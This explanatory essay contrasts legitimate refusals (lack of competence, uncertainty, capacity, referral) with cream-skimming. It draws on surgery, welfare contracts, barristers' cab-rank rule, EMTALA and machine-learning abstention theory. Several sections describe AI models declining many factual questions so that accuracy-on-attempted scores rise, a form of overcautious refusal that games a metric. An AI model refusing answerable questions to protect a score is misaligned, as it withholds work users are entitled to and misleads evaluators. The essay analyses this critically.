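# When Declining a Hard Case Is Right, and How to Tell It from Cream-Skimming

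## What declining a case means and why a score makes it suspect

Declining a case means refusing a request to take it on. Doctors, lawyers, schools and builders all do it, and so do AI models when they reply that they don't know. Machine-learning researchers call it abstention when a model gives no answer to an input. A plumber who looks over a forty-year-old boiler and tells the owner to ring somebody else has declined a case. If the plumber also gives the owner the number of an engineer who knows that make, the refusal is a referral, which sends the case to someone better placed to handle it.

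Most people would think better of that plumber than of one who turns down every old boiler because such jobs take an afternoon and bring bad reviews. The second plumber's practice is usually called cream-skimming, which means accepting easy or profitable cases and avoiding hard ones to improve one's income or score, regardless of the effect on the cases. Critics have accused telephone companies, parcel carriers and private schools of it, as well as contractors in Britain's Work Programme, which from 2011 paid them mainly for getting long-term unemployed people into lasting jobs. *Creaming and Parking in Quasi-Marketised Welfare-to-Work Schemes* (Carter and Whitworth, 2015) quotes the government's own evaluators, who concluded that contractors were favouring the clients most likely to find work and neglecting the rest. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee took the same view in *Work programme*,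 and noted that contractors were spending less than half of what they had promised on the people who were hardest to help.

### Good grounds for saying no

Three grounds for declining are legitimate: lack of competence, uncertainty too great for the stakes, and scarce capacity.

*Prospective Patients*, a professional rule from the American Medical Association (AMA), lets a doctor decline to provide care beyond the doctor's competence or scope of practice. A doctor may also decline for lack of the resources to treat the person safely, or because a new patient's needs could seriously compromise the care of existing patients. The AMA adds a condition to this last reason, which is that the duty to accept is stronger when the new patient's medical need is greater. It adds no such condition for competence, which makes sense because a patient's greater need does not make a surgeon able to do an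 operation.

Machine learning is more concerned with uncertainty. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) deals with software that tries to identify a molecule from its mass spectrum, a record of the masses of the molecule's fragments. In many applications no identification is better than a wrong one, so the software withholds its guess when confidence is low, and an expert can review the guess later. Low confidence need not mean a lack of competence, since even the best chemist may face a spectrum that fits four molecules equally well. The acceptance threshold, the chance of success below which one declines, depends on how much harm an error would do and on what will happen to the case if it is declined.

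None of these grounds has anything to do with the decliner's own record.

### How refusal improves a score

Coverage is the share of incoming cases that one accepts. If ten families approach a maths tutor and the tutor takes on eight of the children, the tutor's coverage is 80%. If all eight pass the exam, the tutor can truthfully advertise that every pupil passed, but that claim leaves out the two children the tutor declined.

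Selective risk is the failure rate among accepted cases alone. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives coverage and selective risk as fractions. Out of N cases, let C be the number that one accepts and gets right, and E the number that one accepts and gets wrong. Coverage is then (C + E)/N, and selective risk is E/(C + E). Selective risk doesn't include N, so a declined case has no effect on it, whatever happens to the case afterwards. If someone declines everything, their coverage is zero and their selective risk is undefined, because the fraction is zero over zero.

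A surgeon's death rate is a score of this kind. Suppose a surgeon sees 100 patients in a year. Ninety are routine cases, and 2% of them die if the surgeon operates. The other ten are hard cases, and 20% of them die if the surgeon operates, compared with 50% if nobody does. A surgeon who operates on everyone should expect 1.8 deaths among the routine patients and 2 among the hard ones, for a death rate of 3.8%. If the surgeon refuses the hard cases and nobody else operates on them, the surgeon's published rate should fall to 2.0%, but expected deaths among all 100 patients rise from 3.8 to 6.8, because five of the hard cases die instead of two.

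An operation that lowers a hard patient's risk from 50% to 20% is plainly worth having. A surgeon protecting the score would still avoid that patient, because 20% is far above the surgeon's current average of 3.8%. Any patient whose risk exceeds that average will push the rate up, however much the operation would help.

The same arithmetic applies to tests of AI models on factual questions. SimpleQA, a question set OpenAI released in 2024, comes with a measure that *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) calls "correct given attempted", the share of right answers among the questions a model tried. *The FACTS Leaderboard*, by Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues at Google (2025), reports a similar measure for 2,104 hard trivia questions. GPT-5 mini declined 67.6% of the questions and got 16.0% of the whole set right, while GPT-5.1 declined 11.3% and got 43.2% right. Among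 attempted questions only, GPT-5 mini comes out slightly ahead, 49.6% to 48.7%. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this measure encourages models to decline questions, just as plain accuracy encourages them to guess.

Combining overall accuracy with accuracy on attempted questions reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. SimpleQA's combined score is the harmonic mean of the two. A model that attempts every question and gets 30% right scores 30%. A model that attempts fewer than a quarter of the questions and gets 80% of those right scores about the same, even though it answers only 19% of all questions correctly.

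Low coverage doesn't prove anything improper, though. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two imaginary models. The first answers 5% of questions and is right 99% of the time when it answers; the second answers 80% and is right 90% of the time. Of all questions, the first gets 0.05% wrong and 4.95% right, while the second gets 8% wrong and 72% right. These figures don't settle which model is better at choosing what to decline, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it gave only the 5% of answers in which it was most confident. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare error rates at equal coverage. A researcher can do this by moving a threshold if the model attaches a confidence to each answer, but can't adjust a surgeon's coverage that way.

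### Case mix and risk adjustment

Case mix is the distribution of difficulty among the cases that a provider accepts. Two equally skilled driving instructors may have very different pass rates if one teaches farm children who have driven tractors for years and the other teaches nervous adults. Differences in case mix are common in medicine. *A systematic review of the accessibility, acceptability, safety, efficiency, clinical effectiveness*, which covers private cataract and orthopaedic clinics, includes several studies in which private patients were healthier or younger than public ones.

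It can be hard to tell how much of a gap in results comes from case mix. UA.News' *Study in England finds fewer complications in private hospitals* summarises research on 391,371 hip replacements that England's National Health Service (NHS) funded between 2013 and 2022. Serious complications followed 2.1% of the operations in private hospitals and 6.5% of those in NHS hospitals. The pattern held among lower-risk patients too, which suggests that case mix does not explain the whole gap. But the data did not include the complexity of each case, and the researchers did not conclude that the type of hospital caused the difference.

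The standard remedy is risk adjustment, which corrects an outcome score for how difficult the accepted cases were. Diving competitions do something like it when they multiply the judges' marks by the difficulty of the dive. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Cardiac Surgery Risk Adjustment* explains the need to parents: a hospital with low-risk patients may have a very low death rate, and this does not mean that it would do as well with complicated ones. (The hospital's own figures are unadjusted, for lack of a standard method.) The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), in *Risk Adjustment* (2017), give a common formula:

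risk-adjusted rate = (observed rate / expected rate) × reference population rate

The expected rate is the rate all providers together would have had with patients like these, given their ages, past illnesses and other conditions at the start of care.

We can apply this to the surgeon with 100 patients by assuming that surgeons nationally have the same results with each type of patient and see the same mix. If the surgeon operates on everyone, the observed and expected rates are both 3.8%, so their ratio is 1. If the surgeon refuses the hard ten, both rates are 2.0%, and the ratio is still 1. The correction removes the reward for refusing, but the ratio doesn't reflect the three extra deaths, because they occur among people the surgeon never operated on. The correction also depends on the records. If nothing in them distinguishes the hard ten from the other ninety, the expected rate stays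 at 3.8% whoever the surgeon accepts, and refusing the ten lowers the ratio to about 0.53.

The formula also assumes, as CMS spell out, that the provider would do equally well, relative to expectation, with the patients of the reference population. Where quality differs between groups of patients, they suggest looking at each risk group separately. A surgeon who refuses every hard patient would have no patients in the high-risk group.

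### The same refusals for a good reason

If the surgeon instead sends all ten hard patients to a colleague who loses only 10% of such patients, expected deaths fall to 2.8, one fewer than if the surgeon had operated on everyone.

| What the surgeon does with the ten hard patients | Surgeon's coverage | Surgeon's mortality rate | Expected deaths among all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operates on them | 100% | 3.8% | 3.8 |
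| Refuses them, and nobody operates | 90% | 2.0% | 6.8 |
| Refers them to the better colleague | 90% | 2.0% | 2.8 |

The surgeon's own figures are the same for the referral that saved a life and the refusal that caused three deaths. Risk adjustment does not help, because the adjusted ratio is also the same. The colleague's score may suffer because she is skilled enough to take the hard cases. If she has ninety routine patients of her own, with the usual 2% mortality, the ten referred patients raise her rate to 2.8%, and an unadjusted league table ranks her below the surgeon who sent them. The central difficulty in judging refusals is that proper and improper ones affect the score in the same way, so telling them apart requires knowing where the patients went and why.

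Research on surgeons whose results are public shows the same ambiguity. According to Shahian (2017), risk aversion may deny high-risk patients operations, but it may also match them better with more skilled surgeons.

The evidence on New Zealand's private hospitals fits both cream-skimming and justified refusal. Newton reports in *Concern two-tier health system emerging* that the planned operations the public system outsourced to them were consistently simpler than those it kept, by 0.2 to 0.3 on a scale where 1 is standard complexity. That looks like skimming, and recent contracts guarantee the private hospitals large numbers of simple cases. But only four private hospitals had intensive care units, and another eight offered high-dependency care, which is a lower level. A hospital without intensive care ought to turn away patients who are likely to need it.

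A provider that sends a patient elsewhere may be doing so to save money. In the Chinese city of Qingdao, long-term care providers receive a flat rate per patient. In *An Initial Analysis of the Effects of a Long-Term Care Insurance*, one staff member said that severely disabled people with repeated infections could cost 300 to 500 yuan a day, so the provider could not accept them and suggested a transfer to hospital. A hospital may well be the right place for someone with constant infections, but the reason the staff member gave was money. *Physician payment methods* describes how a fixed payment per patient tempts practices to reject sicker people, which is cream-skimming, or to refer them out, which health economists call "dumping".

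Even patient dumping can leave patients better off. *Patient dumping, outlier payments, and optimal healthcare payment policy under asymmetric information* cites earlier work by the economist Dranove, who argued that dumping can be efficient when hospitals specialise and patients become concentrated at the ones skilled in treating them. A selfish referral can therefore have the same result as a conscientious one, so a good outcome for the patient does not establish the motive for the referral.

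An innocent pattern can also be mistaken for cream-skimming. *Commissioning healthcare for people with long term conditions* reports that planners in England's NHS struggled to move lower-risk patients, especially people with diabetes, out of the care of hospital specialists. This resembled cream-skimming because the specialists were keeping their easy patients, but the paper considers that explanation very unlikely. Money played little part in the discussions, and the paper attributes the pattern to doctors who did not want to lose control and patients who did not want to change a familiar routine.

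One way to get facts from outside the score is to use a planted case, a test case of known difficulty that an investigator presents as real to see whether the provider accepts it. American health officials use "secret shoppers", callers who pose as patients, to check on the private insurance plans that run much of Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. From 2028, CMS's *Medicaid and Children's Health Insurance Program Managed Care Access, Finance, and Quality* requires states to have an independent body make such checks every year, to test waiting times and find listed doctors who do not offer appointments. According to the National Health Law Program's *Secret Shopper Surveys*, 28 states were already using the method in 2022. These callers test whether patients can get an appointment at all. To detect cream-skimming, an investigator would also have to vary the difficulty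 of the callers' cases. The investigator would also need to reach the providers, and in a 2018 study in Texas, investigators reached only 52% of them.

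## The rule for when declining is right

To tell a proper refusal from an improper one, we need a standard for what the decliner should have done. Engineers needed such a standard early on for machines that read printed characters. Misreading a figure on a cheque does more damage than setting the cheque aside for a clerk, but a machine that sets every cheque aside is useless. C. K. Chow worked out the best compromise in papers published in 1957 and 1970. The second, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, describes the optimum rejection rule and relates the share of errors to the share of rejections. Under this rule, the machine gives its most likely reading if that reading's chance of being correct reaches a fixed threshold, and otherwise rejects the input.

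### How sure is sure enough

The threshold depends on how bad a mistake is compared with no answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs λ points, and declining earns 0. Let q be the chance that the answer would be right. The expected score from answering is then

q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ

Declining always scores zero, so answering is better whenever this expression is positive, which means whenever

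q > λ/(1 + λ)

The fraction on the right is the acceptance threshold. He, He and colleagues (2026) give this derivation for language models in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*.

| Penalty for a wrong answer (λ) | Acceptance threshold | Expected score from answering with an 80% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 |
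| 9 | 90% | −1.0 |

The top row describes most school exams, where a blank earns no more than a mistake, so it makes sense for pupils to guess. In the bottom row, a candidate who is 80% sure of an answer should leave the question blank.

An examiner can also pick the threshold t first and work back to the penalty, which is t/(1 − t). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests of AI models state both numbers in their instructions. (It prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

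*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested language models with a third scoring rule, which scores a right answer 1, a wrong answer 0 and declining t. This rule leads to the same decision and makes the threshold easier to understand. The threshold is the value of declining on a scale where failure is worth 0 and success is worth 1.

The threshold therefore doesn't depend on the decliner's average success rate. A translator with a threshold of 75% is right to take a job with a 76% chance of success, even if their other jobs average 95%.

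The rule requires the true value of q, which nobody knows. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. If the translator believes a job has an 80% chance of success and the real figure is 70%, a penalty of 3 turns an expected gain of 0.2 into an expected loss of 0.2. The translator therefore needs calibration, which means that stated confidence matches the actual frequency of success.

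Even a well-calibrated decliner might not follow the rule. Moon stated it in prompts to 12 versions of small open language models. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made them decline more often, but their average abstention rate fell by 5.5 percentage points. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. Even with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one point. A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model's decisions to decline depend on its chance of being right, though He and colleagues did train a model whose abstention rate rose with the threshold.

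### Risk and coverage on one curve

Coverage and selective risk have formal definitions that allow for partial losses and for decisions made by chance. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, treat a decliner as a pair of functions. One, f, produces an answer to a case X. The other, g, gives the probability of accepting X, which is usually just 1 or 0. If Y is the correct answer and ℓ measures the loss from a mistake, then

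coverage = E[g(X)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) × g(X)] / E[g(X)]

where E means the average over all the cases that might arrive. If every mistake counts as 1 and every acceptance is a plain yes or no, these reduce to the share of cases accepted and the error rate among them.

Each threshold gives one pair of values for coverage and selective risk, and plotting all the pairs gives a risk–coverage curve. Suppose a birdwatcher tries to name the birds in ten photographs and ranks her answers from most to least sure. Her fifth, eighth and tenth answers are wrong. If she gives only her four surest answers, her coverage is 40% and her selective risk is zero. Adding the fifth raises the risk to 20%. The next two are right, so the risk falls to 14% at 70% coverage. It rises to 25% with the eighth answer, falls to 22% with the ninth and ends at 30% when she gives all ten.

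If her confidence were unrelated to her accuracy, the curve would on average be flat at 30%. Researchers often summarise a curve by the area under it, and a smaller area is better. Averaging the birdwatcher's risk over the ten coverage levels gives about 0.13, compared with 0.30 for a random ranking and 0.06 for a ranking that put all three mistakes last.

A decliner's ranking can be good in one field and useless in another. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had one AI model defend its answers to graduate-level science questions while a smaller model challenged them. They kept the 77% of answers that the smaller model accepted without revision. Of these, 84.2% were right, about 30 percentage points more than among the rest. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, weaker pairs of models could produce accepted answers that were no more accurate than the rejected ones, or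 even less accurate. Sedoc and colleagues attributed this to the challenger's lack of subject knowledge.

El-Yaniv and Wiener asked whether a learner could guarantee zero risk without declining everything. Their method keeps every hypothesis that fits the training examples and answers only where all of them agree. If the list of hypotheses is finite and includes the true one, the method never errs, and the share of cases it declines shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples. With infinitely many hypotheses, the guarantee can be worthless because the learner may have to decline every case. They found situations in which this happens to any learner that guarantees zero risk using linear classifiers, a common family that separates cases with a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent.

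### Capping the error rate

Chow's rule requires a numerical penalty for mistakes. When people can't agree on one, they can instead cap the selective risk and accept as many cases as the cap allows. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls this the bounded-improvement model and Chow's approach the cost-based model.

A cap on the average failure rate and a minimum chance of success for each job can give very different advice. Suppose a repair shop promises that no more than 10% of its accepted jobs will fail, and it has 90 easy jobs that each have a 99% chance of success. It can expect 0.9 failures among these. If it added 20 jobs with only a 50% chance each, it would expect 10.9 failures out of 110, which is still under 10%. If it instead accepted only jobs with at least a 90% chance of success, it would decline all 20. A shop whose jobs all had an 85% chance would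 have to turn every customer away to keep the 10% promise. Under a cap on the average, whether a shop can accept a hard job depends on how many easy ones arrive with it.

A cap also needs evidence that the true error rate is below it, since a low rate in a small sample may be luck. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) offers a method that lets a user set a risk level and meets it with high probability. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) does this for question-answering models in the following steps.

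1. Collect calibration data, a set of questions with known answers that played no part in building the model.
2. Run the model on them, and record an uncertainty score for each answer and whether the answer was wrong.
3. Choose a list of K candidate thresholds before looking at those results.
4. For each threshold, count the answers it would accept and the errors among them, and calculate an upper bound on the true error rate.
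5. Use the most permissive threshold whose upper bound is no higher than the cap. If there is none, report that the cap is unattainable.

The simpler of their two bounds, named after the statistician Hoeffding, is

observed error rate + √(ln(K/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of accepted answers and δ is the chance of failure that the user will tolerate. Dividing δ by K allows for the fact that testing many thresholds gives many chances to be fooled by luck.

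Suppose the cap is 10%, δ is 5% and there are ten candidate thresholds. One of them accepts 400 calibration answers, of which 20 are wrong. The observed error rate is 5%, but the bound is about 13%, so the threshold fails. With the same error rate among 1,600 accepted answers, the bound falls to about 9% and the threshold passes. The other option, the Clopper–Pearson bound, is an exact calculation for error counts. It is about 8.5% for the 400 answers, so the threshold would pass with the smaller sample.

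With probability at least 1 − δ, any threshold this procedure returns has a true selective risk within the cap. The proof holds only if the candidate thresholds are fixed in advance and tested at the corrected level. Dong and Shinnou's pseudocode tries every observed score as a threshold and omits the correction, so the proof doesn't cover it.

The guarantee also assumes that future questions resemble the calibration questions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* shows what can go wrong when they don't, though its selector, a separately trained component that decides which answers to release, had no such guarantee. On TriviaQA, the question set used for its calibration, the selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate from 23.0% to 14.5% compared with a simpler confidence filter. On a different set, NQ-Open, it scored worse than a system that declined every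 question.

Some guarantees instead cap the rate of wrong answers among all cases, including those the system declines. A system that answers 10% of questions and gets half of those wrong has a 5% rate by this measure, though its selective risk is 50%.

### When someone else could take the case

So far, we have assumed that declining has the same value in every case. In practice, a declined case goes somewhere else, where its prospects may be better or worse. Machine-learning researchers study this problem as "learning to defer", and Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) is one of the founding papers. Their rule defers when the expert is more likely than the model to be right, with no penalty for consulting the expert.

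Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, add a cost. They consider a cheap model that can pass an input on to a more expensive one, and prove that it should do so when

alternative's chance of success − own chance of success > cost of passing the case on

A model should defer if it has a 60% chance of success, the alternative has a 90% chance, and the penalty for deferring is equivalent to 10 percentage points, because the 30-point gain exceeds the penalty. If its own chance is 30%, the alternative's is 32%, and the penalty is 5 points, it should keep the case, however unsure it is, because deferring would gain only 2 points.

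Low confidence alone is not a reason to defer. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a simple confidence threshold works when the alternative is equally reliable on every case, because deferring then helps most where confidence is lowest. The threshold can fail when the alternative is a specialist who is excellent on some cases and poor on others. It also wastes effort on cases that nobody can get right, such as images mislabeled at random, where the larger model does no better than the smaller one.

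When there are several experts, the comparison should be with the best one for the case at hand, as *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proves. An expert's reliability may also change over time, so *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) replaces the fixed figure with the expert's current chance of being right. It might then be right to refer fewer cases to a radiologist at the end of a night shift than at the start.

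Whether declining is right also depends on delay. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a language model that can send questions to human experts with a queue. Each deferred question takes up an expert's time and makes later questions wait longer. If M is the total loss from adding one question to the queue and L is the loss from a wrong answer, the best policy is to defer when the model's chance of being right is below 1 − M/L. If L is 100 and M is 20, the threshold is 80%. If a backlog raises M to 60, the threshold drops to 40%, and the model should answer many questions that it would have deferred before the backlog.

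Saketos and colleagues assume that the system can check its answer only when an expert reviews the question. Their algorithm therefore starts with a worst-case estimate of its own accuracy, so it defers more at first and gets the feedback it needs to correct itself. A surgeon has the reverse problem, seeing results only for the operations they perform.

### One patient, two right answers

Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of survival without treatment and a 70% chance if the local surgeon operates. A specialist in another city would give the patient an 80% chance, but the journey and the delay lower that by 4 points, to 76%. The local surgeon should refer the patient, because 76% is better than 70%.

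Now suppose there is no specialist. The best alternative to the local operation is no treatment, at 50%, and the surgeon should operate.

| Choice | Patient's chance of survival | Expected deaths added to the local surgeon's record |
|---|---|---|
| Local surgeon operates | 70% | 0.30 |
| Surgeon refers to the specialist | 76% | 0 |
| Surgeon refuses and nobody operates | 50% | 0 |

A surgeon who cared only about raw mortality would decline in both situations, since a 30% risk of death is far above almost any surgeon's average. Declining happens to be correct when the specialist exists, but when there is no specialist, it lowers the patient's chance of survival by 20 percentage points.

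The surgeon's skill and the patient's illness are the same in both situations, but the best alternative differs. The proper threshold for accepting the patient is the value of that alternative, which is 76% with the specialist and 50% without. No fixed threshold gets both situations right, because it would have to be above 70% in the first and between 50% and 70% in the second.

The two mistakes also differ in size. Operating when referral was available lowers the patient's chances by 6 points, while refusing when nobody else can operate lowers them by 20. This difference matters a lot when the surgeon isn't certain that the specialist will accept the patient. If patients the specialist turns away go untreated, referral gives a better chance than the local operation only when the specialist accepts at least 77% of referrals.

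The specialist's 80% also has to apply to this patient. If it is a published average for healthier people, this patient's figure might be lower, and below 74% the local operation becomes the better choice. The advantage of transfer also disappears if the journey lowers the patient's chances by 10 points or more.

### Better answers or better refusals

Selective risk can fall because a decliner has become better at choosing what to decline, or because it has become better at the work. Zhang and colleagues separate the two for language models. At coverage c, they write selective risk as

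r₀/c − A − D(1 − c)/c

where r₀ is the original error rate with no abstention. A is the net number of answers that training corrected, as a share of the questions answered. D is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. One version of it declines 30 questions, 24 of which it would have got wrong, and doesn't change its other answers. It makes 16 errors in 70 answers, a selective risk of 23%. A second version declines equally well but has also learned the right answers to seven of the 16 questions the first gets wrong, so its selective risk is 13%. Judged by selective risk, the second version looks much better at knowing its limits, although D is 80% for both.

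Zhang and colleagues compared a model trained to abstain with the original model, whose less certain answers they filtered out. When the filter used a strong measure of confidence, about 84% of the questions declined by either method were ones the original model would have got wrong. The trained model's remaining advantage came from better answers. A hospital's falling death rate is similarly ambiguous, since its surgeons may have become better at operating or pickier about patients.

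A decision-maker can also decline the right number of cases but choose the wrong ones. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) had models decide whether to solve a maths problem or delegate it before attempting an answer. One model chose to solve 82.4% of the problems, close to the 81.8% that it could solve. Yet only 79.0% of its decisions were correct, slightly fewer than the 81.8% that would have been correct if it had kept every problem.

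### Who gets declined

Average accuracy can also hide differences between groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) tested image and text classifiers on five datasets and found that letting them abstain raised average accuracy on all five. On a set of celebrity photographs, however, it lowered accuracy for the group on which the classifier was already worst. On a set of sentence pairs, having the classifier answer only half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst.

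In one of their examples, this happens because doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a classifier trained to find the fluid in X-rays may learn to detect the tube instead. It can then be confidently wrong about patients who have the fluid but no tube, whose illness may have gone unnoticed. A confidence threshold doesn't catch these mistakes because it removes only uncertain answers. Jones and colleagues reduced the problem by training classifiers to be about equally accurate for every group before any abstention, but this requires knowing the groups during training.

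A guarantee on overall error doesn't protect each group either. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) found that a standard method with a single threshold exceeded its error limit in up to 47% of trials after a moderate change in the mix of groups. They then set separate thresholds for groups defined by subject and difficulty. On one set of science questions, this eliminated the observed violations for two of three models but reduced coverage by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder set, some models declined every question.

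Groups can thus have equal error rates but receive very unequal service. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) checked this for software that predicts pupils' answers and abstains when unsure. The software abstained 19–22% of the time for every gender category, but 15–18% of the time for younger year groups and 22–29% for older ones. The paper does not treat this as unfair, because it finds that no group is declined more often than the difficulty of its cases warrants. Older pupils may be better off if a teacher reviews the cases the software declines, but they get less help if nobody does.

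## Referring a case beyond one's competence

Chow's rule and its successors assume that whoever declines a case wants the best result for it. Professional bodies can't rely on that, so they tell their members which reasons for refusing are acceptable and which are not.

### What the codes allow and forbid

In Britain, the General Medical Council's *Good Medical Practice* requires doctors to recognise and work within the limits of their competence, and to refer a patient to another suitably qualified practitioner when that serves the patient's needs. They may not refuse or delay treatment because they think the patient caused the illness, for instance by smoking. The AMA's rule on prospective patients lets American doctors decline work beyond their competence but forbids them to discriminate on personal characteristics that have no bearing on the care.

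American lawyers have more freedom. Most states base their codes on the American Bar Association's Model Rules. Rule 1.1 requires a lawyer to bring enough knowledge, skill and preparation to each case, and Rule 1.16 requires lawyers to decline work that would make them break the rules. Inexperience alone doesn't require a lawyer to refuse, because under the official commentary a lawyer can become competent by studying a new field or working with someone who already knows it. Otherwise, lawyers may refuse private clients largely as they please, though a 2013 paper for the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers in England and Wales, notes that the profession urges American lawyers to hesitate if the person would then have no lawyer at all. Under Rule 6.2, a lawyer should not try to avoid a court appointment without good cause, such as an unreasonable financial burden or a client so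 repugnant to the lawyer that the work would suffer.

Barristers, who argue cases in court and usually get their work through solicitors, start from nearly the opposite presumption. Their cab-rank rule is named after the taxi queue, where the driver at the front takes the next passenger. Under the rule in the Bar Standards Board's *BSB Handbook*, a self-employed barrister must accept work from a solicitor if it suits the barrister's experience, seniority and field, regardless of who the client is, what the case is about, whether the client or the state is paying, or whether the barrister thinks the client guilty.

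The rule has a long list of exceptions. Some of them oblige the barrister to refuse, including a conflict of interest, too little time to prepare, and a lack of competence or experience. (Competence here includes the ability to work with vulnerable clients.) The others leave the choice to the barrister, who may refuse if accepting would mean

- working outside ordinary hours or cancelling something already in the diary;
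- risking a negligence claim bigger than the available insurance would cover;
- doing foreign work, or acting for certain foreign lawyers;
- appearing without a junior, in the case of a King's Counsel (a senior barrister) who reasonably thinks the client needs one;
- working for less than a proper fee;
- relying on a solicitor who won't accept liability for the fee or is an unacceptable credit risk;
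- starting before the parties have agreed the fee, or before an advance payment has arrived, or on non-standard terms, unless certain public bodies are paying directly.

A separate rule forbids barristers to withhold their services because a case or client is objectionable, or because of where the client's funding comes from. Guidance in the Legal Services Board's *Reflections on the cab rank rules* (2023) gives the example of legal aid: a barrister may not turn people away because the state would be funding their case. (The Legal Services Board, or LSB, oversees the regulators of the different legal professions.)

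Under the handbook, if papers arrive so late that no suitable advocate would have time to prepare properly, a barrister need not refuse the case for lack of time, and must accept it if the cab-rank rule applies. The client is better off with a rushed barrister than with none, just as the local surgeon was right to operate when there was no specialist.

American emergency departments have the strictest duty. The Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act of 1986 (EMTALA) applies to hospitals that take part in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. Such a hospital must examine anyone who comes to its emergency department for treatment, whether or not they can pay. If it finds an emergency, it must stabilise the patient or arrange a proper transfer. It may transfer an unstable patient only if the patient asks in writing or a doctor certifies that the expected benefits outweigh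 the risks. The receiving hospital must have agreed and have room and qualified staff, and the first hospital must send the records and use suitable transport. A hospital with a specialised unit, such as a burns unit, may not refuse a transfer patient who needs that unit if it has capacity.

### What acceptable refusals have in common

Under all these codes, a professional may decline a case only for a reason the profession set in advance. The reason usually concerns the client's interest, and a professional who declines usually owes the client some help finding someone who can do the work.

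When the grounds for declining a case are fixed in advance, an outsider can check a barrister's stated reason against them. The exception for lack of competence protects the client, but the exceptions for fees, credit and insurance protect only the barrister.

The duty to help the person find someone else varies most. EMTALA requires a hospital transferring a patient to find another that will accept them. The BSB Handbook requires barristers to consider whether a client would be better served by someone more senior, more junior or with different experience, and to tell the client if so. A barrister who gives up a case after accepting it must get the client's consent or clearly explain the reasons, and should try to leave enough time to find another lawyer. The cab-rank exceptions themselves don't require barristers to explain a refusal, so the reason for refusing a case at the start is easier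 to conceal than the reason for dropping it later.

A surgeon who declines a risky case to keep a low death rate could claim to lack the competence for it, a reason every profession accepts. A referral to someone better is harder to fake, and researchers have looked for such referrals among heart patients.

### How a permitted reason can hide a forbidden one

John Flood and Morten Hviid, two professors who examined the cab-rank rule for the LSB in 2013, describe an American case that shows how easily a lawyer can substitute one reason for refusing a client for another. In 1997 the Massachusetts Commission Against Discrimination ruled against a lawyer who represented only women in contested divorces and had turned a man away. Flood and Hviid cite the legal scholar Charles Wolfram's point that she could lawfully have refused the same man by saying that his case didn't fit her speciality, which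 would have left him no better off.

A professional's claim that a case is beyond their competence is hard to challenge because they usually know most about whether it is true. Their past work gives outsiders some evidence. For example, a barrister who claims to be inexperienced in fraud after ten fraud trials needs to explain that claim.

A barrister's claim to have a full diary is even harder to check. In a 2023 paper described in Legal Futures' *“Relatively straightforward” for barristers to avoid cab-rank rule*, the LSB observed that clients don't normally see a barrister's diary and can't always test a claim that the fee was too low. It called the exemptions "in the gift of the barrister". It also thought privileged clients were less likely to be refused under them, since vulnerable people often lack both the money and an understanding of the rule.

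The handbook closes some loopholes. A barrister who never proposed a fee, or never answered an offer, can't later refuse the case on the ground that the fee was improper. Before rejecting a solicitor as a credit risk, the barrister must consider alternatives such as payment in advance. But neither provision helps a client whom the barrister turns away by saying they are busy.

No-win-no-fee cases reward cream-skimming most directly. If a barrister would earn £20,000 for winning and nothing for losing, a case with an 80% chance of success is worth £16,000 on average, while one with a 30% chance is worth £6,000 for the same work. Flood and Hviid cite Kunzlik's argument that such fees have a benefit, because they give barristers a reason to weed out weak claims, and that a cab-rank rule would remove this benefit by forcing barristers to accept. The handbook's guidance avoids the conflict by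 letting barristers treat any such fee as improper and refuse the case, so they have no duty to accept the cases where choosing likely winners pays most.

EMTALA's duty to stabilise begins only when the hospital finds an emergency, so a careless examination can miss the emergency and leave the patient without that protection.

### Whether the cab-rank rule works

Regulators have hardly ever punished a breach of the rule. When the Bar Standards Board searched its database in 2013, it found six complaints that specifically concerned it. The Board had dismissed three, closed one without further action and not yet decided another. A disciplinary tribunal had upheld the sixth, against Mark Mullins, who had turned down a case because of his personal beliefs. He received a reprimand and had to pay costs. The LSB wrote in its 2023 paper that enforcement had happened "rarely, if ever".

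That year a group of barristers and other lawyers pledged not to prosecute climate protesters or work on fossil-fuel projects. Some of the barristers reported themselves. The Bar Standards Board decided to take no action, at least until a barrister refused instructions.

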